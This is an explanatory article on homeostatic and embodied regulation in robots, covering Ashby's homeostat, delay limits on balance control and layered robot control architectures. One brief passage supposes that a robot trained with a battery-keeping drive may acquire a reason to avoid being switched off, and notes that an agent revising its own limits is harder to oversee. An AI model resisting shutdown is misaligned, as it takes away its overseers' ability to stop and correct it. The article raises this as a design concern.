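# Homeostatic and Embodied Regulation in Artificial Agents: How It Works and What It Means for Design and Oversight

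## What regulation, drives and embodiment mean in a machine

Homeostatic regulation keeps a quantity inside a system, such as body temperature or battery charge, near a target or within limits despite outside disturbances. Embodied regulation similarly keeps a moving body's posture, grip or gait stable against gravity and knocks. Engineers have long used both kinds of regulation (the governor on a steam engine is a regulator), and both are far older in biology. It is still unsettled how far such regulation should extend into the part of an artificial agent that chooses its actions, and whether it makes the agent easier or harder to predict, oversee and stop.

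Take an 80 kg humanoid robot that carries boxes in a warehouse. It runs on a battery, and its joint motors heat up as it works. A planner, the slower part of its software, receives spoken instructions from staff and chooses the next goal or movement. A low-level controller turns those choices into motor commands and corrects errors without input from the planner.

The robot is imaginary, but comparable machines exist. The Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, weighs 70 kg, monitors its own battery and offers voice interaction built on language models, according to Infobae's *Adiós a los cargadores manuales* (2026). Agility Robotics' Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and updates the control of its 30 motors about a thousand times a second, according to Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos para trabajar* (2026). Fakti's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*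 reports that it can work for up to 90 minutes on each nine-minute charge. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) observes that legged robots' long walks often end because a few joint motors overheat well before the battery is empty.

Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to clear forty boxes from a loading bay before a truck leaves. The robot's battery is at 16 percent and its left knee motor is already warm. What the robot does next depends on how its designers connected battery charge and motor temperature to its behaviour.

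### From a thermostat to a reward

The simplest connection is negative feedback, in which a deviation sets off a change that shrinks the deviation. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) uses the example of a heated water bath with a thermostat, which increases the heating when the bath cools and reduces it when the bath gets too warm. If someone fits one component backwards, the same loop makes every error grow. The warehouse robot's ankles also use negative feedback. As the body tips forward, the controller drives the ankles to push it back.

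Ashby also insists that stability is a property of the whole loop, not of its parts. Two systems that are each stable alone can become unstable when connected, so a robot with a good arm controller and a good pair of legs may still fall over.

Homeostasis is this sort of regulation applied to a system's internal state. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word, and *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) gives his definition as an organism's ability to maintain steady states of operation through internal and external changes. Blood sugar is the standard example. By Ashby's figures, it should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 percent. When it falls, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. The animal also gets hungry and eats, so both glands and behaviour regulate blood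 sugar.

A set point is the target value of a regulated quantity, such as 37 °C for the bath. The robot's battery hardly has one, since a full charge doesn't interfere with the job, and a knee motor has no temperature that it ought to reach. Both instead have a viability range, the band of values within which the robot can go on working. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies cybernetics, the mid-20th-century science of self-regulating systems, to AI agents. It writes the viability condition as x(t) ∈ Ω for all t ≥ 0, which means that the state x stays inside the region Ω at every moment. Its prose describes a looser condition, in which the state can vary widely as long as it keeps returning towards the region. The looser version may be enough for the knee motor, because a short spell above the limit need not cause damage. It isn't enough for the battery, because a robot with no charge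 cannot walk back to the charger.

Interoception is an agent's sensing of its own internal state in a way that influences what it does. Allostasis is anticipatory regulation, as when a robot charges before a long shift or slows down before a ramp that would overheat its knees.

In machine learning, a policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going, and reinforcement learning is a training method that adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The warehouse robot's reward might increase with each box delivered and decrease with each fall. These events happen in the robot's external environment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, distinguishes the external environment from an internal one made up of the organism's own state. A drive is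 a number that grows as internal quantities move away from their set points, and it motivates action.

### Ashby's homeostat

In March 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that still defines much of this subject. He built it from military surplus parts, and its only purpose was to regain stability after a disturbance (Haug, 2016, *The Thinking Machine*).

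The homeostat had four identical units. Each carried a pivoted magnet with a wire that dipped into a trough of water between two electrodes. As the magnet swung off centre, the unit sent the other three a current roughly proportional to the deviation, which pushed on their magnets. The direction and strength of the push could be set for each connection. Some combinations of settings made the four magnets settle at the centre and resist being pushed away, while others made the deviations amplify one another, so the magnets swung away at increasing speed.

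Unusually, each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position held different settings, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch began to step, one position every two or three seconds, until the magnet came back. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The machine had ordinary feedback for small errors and a slower process that changed its own wiring when the feedback failed. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability.

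Ashby tested the homeostat by wiring one unit back to itself and then reversing the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, and the first new setting the machine tried made it stable again. When he reversed the connection a second time, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another trial he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication nobody had considered during the design. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place and unstable once he removed it. Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot wired backwards to the ailerons. The autopilot would keep deepening any roll, whereas a homeostat would deepen it, perhaps dangerously, only until its switches reached a setting that levelled the plane.

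The homeostat showed that fixed parts, blind trial and a limit that triggers the next trial can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without a designer specifying the solution. Haug writes that Ashby considered the return to equilibrium equivalent to a brain's capacity for learning. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, ranked ultrastability among the great philosophical contributions of the time. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's opinion that nobody had yet designed anything closer to a synthetic human brain.

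Ashby's book is more sober about the homeostat. The machine could not improve gradually, because each setting either worked or failed. Once it had adapted to a second environment, it had to adapt to the first again from scratch. The search time also grew steeply with the number of environments a setting had to suit. Ashby supposes that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment and that the search for one environment takes a second. A setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half to find, and one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated version into a simulated robot and reports that adding units increases the time taken.

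The homeostat changed its settings only after a magnet had crossed the line, so it had no allostasis. Ashby concedes that it was useless against sudden lethal events, which for a legged robot include falls. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls a body vulnerable when a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to regulate that state, as a draining battery does to a robot that must walk to its charger. The homeostat was not vulnerable in this sense, because it could search just as well with its magnets at the limits of their range.

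Later writers sometimes give ultrastability a different meaning. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the slow outer loop changes the viability region itself when violations persist, whereas Ashby's switches changed the wiring and left his 45-degree limit fixed. The difference matters to a supervisor because a robot that finds a new gait to keep its knees below a fixed temperature is much easier to vouch for than one that revises the temperature limit.

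### Four degrees of internal regulation

An internal quantity can enter a machine's behaviour to four different degrees:

1. A reading for a human. The charge level appears on an operator's screen, and nothing in the robot uses it.
2. A fixed rule outside the agent's reasoning. At 15 percent the software suspends the task and sends the robot to the charger, whatever the planner has chosen.
3. A quantity that modifies the policy. The charge or the motor temperature is among the things from which the policy computes its actions, so the same warehouse scene can produce different behaviour on different days.
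4. A quantity that defines the reward. Training scores the robot by how far it reduces the deviation of its internal quantities from their set points.

In the example of the forty boxes and the battery at 16 percent, a robot with only a screen keeps working until somebody notices or it collapses. With the fixed rule, it stops after a few boxes and goes to charge, which will annoy the worker but is predictable to anyone who has read the manual. If charge modifies the policy, the robot may take shorter steps or lighter loads from the start, and an observer who cannot see the battery level may not understand why. If charge defines the reward, moving boxes earns reward only through its effect on the battery, unless the designers add a separate reward for the task.

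The Walker S2 seems to manage its power mostly by fixed rule. When one of its two battery modules runs low, the robot walks to a station, swaps the module in under three minutes and resumes work, according to Diario Popular's *Presentaron un robot humanoide capaz de cambiar su batería sin intervención humana*. It also chooses between running on one battery or two by weighing remaining charge against task priority, which a short table of thresholds could do without deliberation. Candia-Rivera (2026), in the review *Interoceptive machine framework*, would probably not count such a routine as interoception. He distinguishes interoceptive variables from "passive telemetry" and requires them to shape the choice of policy and take part in regulation on several timescales. The charging rule does meet the looser definition above, which requires only some influence on behaviour.

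The examples involving motor heat span several degrees of regulation, and all are on four-legged robots. Ordinary motor protection is a fixed rule that activates above a temperature threshold and disturbs the robot's walking, as *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) notes. That paper's method reaches the third degree by using a residual policy, a second learned policy that adds corrections to the first and adapts the robot's behaviour to motor temperature.

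A walking policy trained by Ségas and colleagues is hard to place in this scheme. Its reward favored lowering the temperature at which the hottest motors would eventually settle, but the policy never received a temperature reading. With a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes under a learned baseline policy. Under the new policy it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and the hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. Heat helped define the reward during training, but no temperature reading influences the finished robot's gait, so the degree of regulation needs to be assessed separately for training and for operation.

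A policy that cannot respond to motor temperature may perform worse when the motors are cool. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) also penalised overheating in training, and its robot walked for long periods under a 3 kg load without crossing the temperature threshold. But the robot kept its cautious posture even when the motors were cool, so it struggled on steep slopes and stairs. The paper proposes letting behaviour depend on motor temperature, which is the third degree.

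### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for more internal regulation in machines may mean either of two things. The first is an engineering claim that a body needs fast automatic control, because the planner is too slow to correct the ankles many times a second. The second, which is disputed, is that an agent needs drives of its own, so that its internal condition gives it reasons to act beyond the task that people set. Candia-Rivera supports a version of the second claim. He argues that present embodied systems act "without genuine concern" and that agents would be more robust if they set priorities by their own operating limits, though he says he is not suggesting that they would feel anything.

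The two claims are easy to confuse because the term "homeostasis" covers both. Ashby encouraged this by putting the reflexes inside an animal and an antelope's search for a river on one continuous scale, governed by the same principles. The two occur together in animals, but a robot's designer can install one without the other.

The main argument for automatic balance is that corrections must be fast, which doesn't apply to managing battery charge. A low-level controller making a thousand corrections a second acts 5.4 million times during a 90-minute charge. A planner that needed ten seconds for every decision could still check the battery 540 times in that period, and it could check motor temperature more than a hundred times in the 19 minutes that the baseline quadruped lasted. The need for automatic balance therefore doesn't show that charge has to be a motive rather than a number that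 the planner reads.

If a human operator replaces the planner and steers the warehouse robot by remote control, the ankles need exactly the same corrections as before, but the robot needs no drive because the operator can watch the battery. Conversely, a software agent in a simulated world can have a hunger-like drive without having to balance, and its success there would not show how to keep an 80 kg robot upright.

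Someone could still connect the claims by arguing that good judgement develops from having a body to maintain. That additional premise needs its own evidence that agents with drives outperform agents that only monitor their internal state.

The two claims also raise different worries about stopping the robot. If the body depends on fast control, cutting the power may drop 80 kg of machinery onto someone standing nearby. If the robot has a drive to keep its battery charged, training may have given it a reason to avoid being switched off.

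## Why a body needs fast automatic control

A standing robot is always starting to fall, and the speed of the fall determines how soon something must correct it. The simplest useful model is an inverted pendulum, which treats the 80 kg warehouse robot as a single mass on a stiff leg that pivots at the ankle. Put the mass at height l = 0.9 m. For small tilts, gravity accelerates the tilt θ in proportion to the tilt itself:

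θ″ = (g/l)θ

Here g is 9.81 m/s², one prime means rate of change and two primes mean acceleration. The further the robot leans, the faster it tips, so the tilt grows exponentially with a time constant of √(l/g), about 0.30 s. A robot that starts at rest with a lean of one degree leans about five degrees after 0.7 s and nearly fourteen after one second. The robot's weight doesn't appear in the equation, so an 8 kg robot of the same height would fall just as fast.

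### The longest delay that can work

Suppose a controller measures the tilt and the tilt rate and drives the ankles against both, but each measurement takes τ seconds to affect the ankles. The equation becomes

θ″ = (g/l)θ − pθ(t−τ) − dθ′(t−τ)

where p and d are gains, which set how strongly the ankles respond to tilt and to tilt rate. For a short delay, the old readings relate to the current ones by θ(t−τ) ≈ θ − τθ′ + ½τ²θ″ and θ′(t−τ) ≈ θ′ − τθ″. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

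(1 − dτ + ½pτ²)θ″ + (d − pτ)θ′ + (p − g/l)θ = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a damped spring, which settles only if its stiffness, damping and inertia are all positive:

- Positive stiffness requires p > g/l. The ankles must push back harder than gravity pulls.
- Positive damping requires d > pτ. Delay uses up damping because an old reading understates the tilt of a falling body.
- Positive inertia requires dτ − ½pτ² < 1. A controller that reacts too hard to old readings overcorrects.

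The stiffness and damping conditions set lower limits on the gains, while the inertia condition limits how large they can be. Since d > pτ, the quantity dτ − ½pτ² is greater than ½pτ², which is greater than ½(g/l)τ² because p > g/l. All three conditions can therefore hold only if ½(g/l)τ² < 1, which means τ < √(2l/g).

The warehouse robot's delay limit is about 0.43 s, the time a dropped wrench takes to fall 0.9 m. The approximation is unreliable at delays that long, but *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) analyzes the full delayed equation for a pendulum on a cart and finds the same limit. As the delay approaches this limit, the range of workable gains shrinks to a single point.

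### Why the usable delay is much shorter

A robot could tolerate a delay close to 0.43 s only with perfect sensors, unlimited ankle torque and exactly the right gains. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) calculated how much longer a stick must be if the response to tilt may be wrong. An error of 10 percent raised the minimum length from 0.707 m to 1.665 m, and an error of 50 percent raised it to 6.432 m. The minimum length grows with the square of the delay, so for a robot of fixed height the same errors cut the longest workable delay to about 0.28 s and 0.14 s. An error of 10 percent is realistic, since *Virtual stick balancing* estimated from the performance of 27 volunteers with a simulated stick that people's own error in responding to tilt is at most 14 percent.

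Sensor noise also does more harm as the delay grows. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that for any controller, the worst-case amplification of noise is at least e^(delay/time constant). For the warehouse robot, that minimum is 1.2 at a delay of 50 ms and 4.1 at 0.43 s. A controller that uses only tilt and tilt rate does far worse than this minimum near its limit, where small disturbances produce large swings.

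The foot's contact with the floor also limits how much torque the ankle can use. If an ankle motor pushes too hard, the foot rolls up onto its toes and the ankle loses its leverage. With toes 15 cm ahead of the ankle, an 80 kg robot can use at most about 118 newton-metres, enough to hold a steady lean of about 9.5 degrees. Ankles at that limit could absorb a shove that sets the body moving at 0.5 m/s if they responded without delay, but only 0.12 m/s with a delay of 0.43 s, because the fall grows about fourfold before any correction arrives. Weaker motors lower both figures, and after a harder shove the robot has to take a step.

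A stable controller can still recover too slowly. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) simulated mammals from 1 gram to 10 tonnes with this kind of controller. Even with the best gains, recovery from a push took about 7.7 times as long as the delay, so a robot that must recover within 0.43 s can tolerate a delay of only about 56 ms. The simulated body had to settle without overshooting, and a robot that may sway a little can tolerate a longer delay. Based on these calculations, a practical limit of roughly a tenth of a second seems reasonable.

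People have trouble balancing even at delays below the theoretical limit. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* (Rasman, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), volunteers stood strapped to a motorised backboard that moved in response to their ankle torque after an added delay. This came on top of the body's own delay in standing, which is 100 to 160 ms. All 13 volunteers stood easily with 20 ms added, but with 200 ms or more, every one reached the limits of the simulated balance at least once in a minute.

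The same study also shows that people can learn to balance with delays beyond this limit. Sixteen people practised for 100 minutes over five days with 400 ms of added delay, more than the maximum of 300 to 340 ms predicted by earlier models. By the last minute of training, they stayed within the sway limits 97 percent of the time, although only four never reached those limits and everyone still swayed far more than normal. Rasman and colleagues conclude that the nervous system learned to connect the delayed motion with its own earlier commands. The 0.43 s limit therefore applies to controllers that react only to old readings. A controller that uses its recent commands to predict the present can tolerate longer delays, but it still can't predict outside disturbances such as a shove.

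### How old a model's information is

The planner in a modern robot is often a large neural network, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists latencies of about 100 ms for the model π0, 160 ms for OpenVLA, 200 ms for RT-2 and 330 ms for WorldVLA. Most of these figures come from the models' original papers, so they were measured on different hardware. At these latencies, a model makes about three to ten decisions a second. Industrial robot controllers need inputs at least 500 times a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026).

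All of these latencies are below 0.43 s, so the pendulum calculation alone doesn't rule out balancing with such a model. But latency is only the minimum age of the information the robot acts on. If a model takes 160 ms to process each image and starts on a new one only when it finishes, the robot acts on each output until the next one arrives. By then, the image used for the old output is 320 ms old. At 330 ms per image, it can be 660 ms old.

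Designers usually compensate for a slow model with action chunks. The model predicts several future actions at once, and the robot executes them while the model computes the next set. In a *VLALagBench* (2026) example, the model predicts ten actions, and the robot carries out five before switching to a newer chunk. Chunks let a slow model supply commands at a high rate, but those commands still rely on older observations. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) therefore measures latency, from observation to received action, separately from the number of inferences per second.

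A chunk that covers half a second at 50 actions a second contains 25 actions, and the last one depends on an image at least half a second old. If someone bumps the robot just after the camera takes that image, none of the actions accounts for the bump. This may not matter if the robot is reaching for a box and nothing disturbs it, because the model's prediction was right. A chunk becomes outdated only as fast as events depart from that prediction, which can be very fast for a robot on two legs.

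The joins between chunks also cause trouble, because each chunk starts from a different image and may place the arm somewhere different from the last. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *NebulaVLA*, recorded abrupt jumps at the joins on an AgiBot A2, a two-armed robot. They changed the model so that each new chunk had to begin with the actions still waiting from the old one, which reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by an average of 25.6 percent.

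### Taking the large model out of the loop

Another remedy is to control the motors without waiting for the large model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, split a vision-language-action model into two parts. A large backbone interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small action head combines the backbone's latest interpretation with a new camera image to produce a chunk of actions.

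In the synchronous version, every chunk waits for both the backbone and the head to finish. In DASH, the asynchronous version, the two run in parallel, and the head uses the backbone's latest interpretation. The head's path took 50 ms regardless of backbone size, so DASH held 20 Hz throughout, while the synchronous rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 Hz as the backbone grew from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters.

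The researchers tested both versions in RoboTwin, a simulator that normally freezes its world while the model computes. They changed it to keep the world moving, then ran 250 episodes across 50 manipulation tasks for each configuration. They also tested the asynchronous version with ordinary training, which never gave the head old interpretations.

| Backbone size | Synchronous latency | Synchronous rate | Synchronous success | Asynchronous success, ordinary training | DASH success |
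|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 103 ms | 9.7 Hz | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2B | 132 ms | 7.6 Hz | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4B | 183 ms | 5.5 Hz | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8B | 243 ms | 4.1 Hz | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

With ordinary training, the faster asynchronous version did no better than the synchronous one at any size. Gains appeared only once the head had trained on stale interpretations, and they were modest. With 250 episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the one-point advantage at 0.8B could easily be chance.

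In a separate test at the 4B scale, removing the head's own image encoder while leaving the backbone unchanged lowered success from 69.5 to 55.0 percent. Part of the drop was probably due to lost training, since the encoder had been trained on robot data and the backbone had not. The result still suggests that the fast part of a robot needs its own visual input.

On a real humanoid with dexterous hands, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous version. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but DASH was not only asynchronous; it also had a better method of aligning overlapping chunks. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that alignment.

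The tasks, such as putting a toy car on a plate, were also quasi-static, so a short hesitation did little harm. The study is decent evidence that a larger backbone doesn't have to slow a robot's hands, but it didn't test balance. DASH's 20 Hz is also far below the roughly 1,000 updates a second that Digit 5's motors receive.

Whole-body benchmarks can also fail to test whether a policy can keep a robot upright by itself. *Language-Forcing* (Li, Ye et al., 2026) compared policies on simulated humanoid tasks such as kicking a football and opening a door. Every policy ran on top of the same motion-tracking controller, so the success rates don't show whether any of them could keep a humanoid upright without it.

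### Reflexes and the limits of reacting

Animals also respond at different speeds. When something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, a spinal reflex begins after as little as 20 ms, according to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*. A slower reflex that involves the brain's motor cortex begins at 50 to 60 ms, and the fastest voluntary response at 90 to 100 ms. A human operator who had to approve each of a balancing robot's corrections would therefore delay each one by at least a tenth of a second, so people can set the robot's goals and limits but can't authorise its individual corrections.

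Even reflexes are slower than these onset times suggest, because a muscle needs time to build up force. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues estimate the total delay at 31 × M^0.21 ms for a mammal of M kilograms, or about 78 ms at 80 kg. By their formulas, a mammal of that size would need about 630 ms to use this kind of feedback to recover from a push, but would fall the length of its legs in about 420 ms.

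Researchers infer that animals recover from pushes by using preplanned movements, prediction and the springiness of their muscles, which resists a push before any nerve signal arrives. Mechanical design, such as larger feet, can similarly give a robot some extra time to react, which helps fast computation keep it upright.

### Where the argument stops

The calculation depends on the tilt growing by itself. A robot on a wide wheeled base doesn't have this problem, because it drops back onto its wheels after a small tilt. If its planner is slow, it can stand still and wait.

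A robot arm on a fixed mount can pause between actions without losing its balance. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes one that moved a cup by executing a chunk of 25 actions, then pausing until the next chunk arrived. Each request for a chunk took from 111 ms to 3.65 s, depending on the computing set-up, and the longer delay cut the rate from 17.7 executed actions a second to 5.0. A software agent without a body has no balance to maintain, although delay may lose it money or make it miss a deadline.

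Faster models also weaken the case for a separate fast process. On the AgiBot, Zhao and colleagues cut average latency from 115 to 42 ms by running the two parts of their model at different rates, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports that better hardware is making it more practical to run such models on the robot itself. A single large model that responded in 10 ms would remove most of the delay-based objection to relying on it alone. But designers can also use the extra computing power to run larger models, and DASH's synchronous results show how much this slows them down.

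The fast process can be learned rather than hand-written, like DASH's action head or the walking policies that kept the quadrupeds' motors cool. It also does not have to be an independent module. Zhao and colleagues trained the fast and slow parts of NebulaVLA together in the final stage, so each part's behaviour depends partly on the other's. The pendulum requires only that some path from the sensors to the motors be short enough. A designer could meet that requirement with a few lines of code that an inspector can read, or with a network whose behaviour an inspector can learn only by testing it.

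## How robot control is layered, from reflexes to language models

A fast path from sensors to motors can keep a robot upright, but the rest of the software still has to connect to it. Designs since the 1980s differ mainly in whether a higher layer overwrites a lower layer's signals, chooses among its skills or sends it targets to follow.

### Subsumption

Until about 1985, most researchers built a mobile robot's software as a chain. Sensor readings went into a model of the world, a planner used the model to produce a plan, and an executor carried it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this failed. The world could change while the planner was still computing, and if a step had an unexpected result, the robot could carry out later steps in circumstances they didn't fit. A common symptom was that somebody had to chase the robot after a wrong turn to press its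 emergency stop, which Gat calls "running researcher syndrome".

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided robot control by behaviour. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders without hitting anything, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels build maps and eventually make plans. The designer builds and debugs a complete controller for level 0, never alters it, and adds each further level as a new layer. All the layers run at the same time.

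A layer consists of small modules joined by wires. The modules share no memory, and none controls the rest of its layer. The obstacle-avoidance module, for example, treats each object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds a force towards the desired heading. It issues a movement command only if the combined force is large enough.

In what Brooks called the subsumption architecture, a higher layer takes control by replacing or blocking signals on a lower layer's wires. The lower layer keeps running and gets no signal that this is happening. If the higher layer doesn't produce a result in time, the lower layer's output goes through, so a robot whose exploring layer crashed would still wander without hitting things.

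Gat reports that subsumption robots were soon moving quickly around laboratories while plan-based robots were still computing. Progress stalled with Herbert, a robot that searched offices for soda cans. Gat knew of no time when Herbert had fetched a can without a mistake, and no subsumption robot had matched its abilities by 1998. He quotes a 1991 critique in which Hartley blamed poor modularity. Because higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, a small change to a low-level behaviour could force a redesign of the whole controller. Hartley also objected that the low level should sometimes override the high one. An example is a robot that starts to topple while reaching for a shelf.

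### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

Tooth, a small robot from 1989, also had layers, but its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overwriting their results. It collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and Rocky III, an outdoor robot with the same control method, ran dozens of trials without failing. Gat concedes that Herbert's task was much harder. Tooth was also seriously limited because giving it a different task meant rewriting its program.

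By about 1991, at least three groups working more or less independently had arrived at similar solutions, with three components running side by side:

- The controller contains feedback loops that connect sensors directly to motors, for behaviours such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. Each calculation must finish within a short, fixed time.
- The sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller runs, supplies its parameters and responds when a step goes wrong. It avoids slow computations such as searching through possible plans.
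- The deliberator does the slow computations, including planning. The robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

Gat explains this division by what each component stores. Stored information can become outdated, so the controller stores as little as possible. The sequencer stores a memory of the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future.

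Gat also wanted the controller to "fail cognizantly". Every behaviour on a real robot sometimes fails, but it can be designed to detect its failures so that the other components can respond. If a box slips out of the warehouse robot's hands, the grasping behaviour should report the failure before the sequencer sends the robot to the shelf without it.

In 1998 Gat described the three-layer architecture as the de facto standard. Its main weakness was that programmers usually wrote the behaviours by hand, and the robot could only switch between them. This is awkward for a humanoid, because lifting a box changes its balance and stepping forward changes its reach. The robot walks, stops, steadies itself and only then reaches, a routine that Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* criticises as slow and brittle. Figure makes humanoids and was promoting its own replacement, but it is right that the legs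 have to respond to whatever the arms are carrying.

### One instruction through Helix 02

If the warehouse robot ran Helix 02 and a worker told it to "put the box on the shelf", all three control layers that Figure describes would be active during the task.

System 2, the planner, interprets the scene and the sentence and puts the necessary behaviours in order, such as walking to the box, lifting it and carrying it to the shelf. It doesn't plan footsteps or coordinate the arms with the legs. Its output is a latent goal, a set of numbers that acquire their meaning during training and have no fixed translation into words. Figure's *Helix* describes the original System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that ran 7 to 9 times a second.

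System 1 computes targets for every joint in the body 200 times a second, using the latest latent goal, camera images, fingertip touch and joint positions. At the original System 2's speed, System 1 would compute 22 to 29 sets of targets for each new latent goal, so it could adjust the robot's grip on a shifting box without waiting for the next goal.

System 0 tracks those targets and keeps the robot balanced, sending commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It is a 10-million-parameter network that Figure trained in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion. It receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, but no camera images or instructions. It therefore responds to the weight of the box only as that weight affects the robot's body.

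These claims are Figure's own. The main demonstration is a four-minute video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions, and Figure gives no success rate or number of attempts. Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, although it describes three layers and a separate training process for System 0. The arrangement is closer to Tooth's than to subsumption, since each layer supplies input to the one below. The main change from Gat's architecture is the use of a continuous stream of joint targets instead of a set of hand-written behaviours.

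### What the update rates measure

*WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Its model predicts 32 future steps at a time, each with 72 numbers for the desired body joints, trunk motion and finger positions. The robot executes 20 of these steps over one second before the model plans again from a new image.

The finger targets go straight to the hands. The body and trunk targets go to SONIC, a separate controller that tracks whole-body motion. An encoder compresses ten upcoming frames into 64 numbers, which SONIC's tracking policy combines with feedback about the robot's current state.

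| Step | Helix 02 | WB-WAM with SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| New output from the large model | 7–9 Hz in the original Helix | about 1 Hz |
| Body joint targets | 200 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Tracking and balance decisions | 1,000 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Motor commands | 1,000 Hz | 500 Hz |

By the end of each second of movement, WB-WAM's latest image is at least a second old. That is more than twice the longest delay at which a simple controller could balance the warehouse robot, so SONIC has to do the balancing. The robot's motors receive commands at 500 Hz, but SONIC's tracking policy makes only one decision for every ten commands, or one every 20 ms. That is still well within a practical delay limit of about a tenth of a second, but it shows that an advertised control frequency is hard to interpret without knowing which step it refers to.

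### The planner's vocabulary

*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language-model planner above SONIC on the same type of robot. The planner requests actions such as walking forward half a metre, turning or waving, rather than producing joint targets.

Software at the boundary checks each request before the robot moves. It confirms that the controller and necessary sensors are ready, rejects unsupported requests, keeps distances, speeds and durations within set ranges, and prevents incompatible motions from running at the same time. These checks are simpler than safety filters, which calculate how to change a command to keep the robot in a safe state.

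The planner can choose only from the actions available on its current body. On the G1, these are short walks and turns, stopping, speech and a set of prepared whole-body motions. If none of these motions lifts a box, the robot cannot put a box on a shelf, even if the planner interprets the instruction correctly. Someone watching the robot fail could easily blame the planner when the cause is a missing skill in the layer below.

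A short list of actions also limits what a bad plan can do. If the list contains no throwing motion, the planner can't request a throw. But an action that is acceptable by itself can still be wrong in context, as one of Chen and colleagues' trials shows.

The robot was approaching a man in black to wave to him when he said, "Stop approaching me!" The planner and executor continued the old task while the model that interprets speech processed this, so the robot began another 0.3 m forward movement 1.46 seconds after the request. Once the system had interpreted the request, the robot stopped approaching and did not wave.

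This failure occurred between the person and the planner. Walking forward 0.3 m was a permitted action, so the boundary checks did not block it, and SONIC could already stop a motion in progress. But the spoken request had to pass through a slow model before it could affect the lower layers. In ten trials of each task, the robot halted and recovered a stable stance nine times, but handled a spoken correction during movement only six times.

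### Commands that change on the way down

A command can also change after it leaves the planner. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a model on two humanoids, Tian Gong 2.0 and 3.0. The model outputs a walking velocity, a posture, targets for the head, arms and hands, and a choice between walking, standing and kneeling. Separate software converts these outputs into inputs for the robot's own controllers.

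When the model switches from walking to standing, this software first sets the velocity to zero for about two seconds. The pause makes the transition less abrupt, but anyone comparing the model's output with the robot's movement would find an unexplained delay.

Some commands have no effect past this interface. For example, the model outputs two head commands, but Tian Gong 2.0 can only tilt its head up and down, so the software ignores the other one. If the model commanded a sideways turn to find the shelf, the head wouldn't move. Only the camera image would show this, because the body readings the model receives on that robot don't include the head's position. This is harmless if training has taught the model not to rely on the missing movement.

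Gat's demand that controllers detect their own failures applies to these cases. If a planner treats its commands as successful without checking, it will sometimes continue from a situation that doesn't exist. In Chen and colleagues' system, a receipt from the controller confirms only that the robot's software has handled the command. The system needs evidence from the camera or the robot's state to count the action as complete.

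Another interface lies between the controller and the motors. If motor protection activates there because a knee motor is hot, the warehouse robot could receive the same instruction as on a cool morning, produce the same joint targets and still walk differently. The planner cannot allow for this unless motor temperature is one of its inputs.

### What the planner learns from

Lower layers also influence the planner's training. Qin and colleagues collected their robot demonstrations by having people steer the G1 through SONIC, so the recordings contain movements as SONIC performed them. A motion that SONIC can't perform is unlikely to appear in a successful demonstration, and a model trained only on these recordings would have little chance to learn it.

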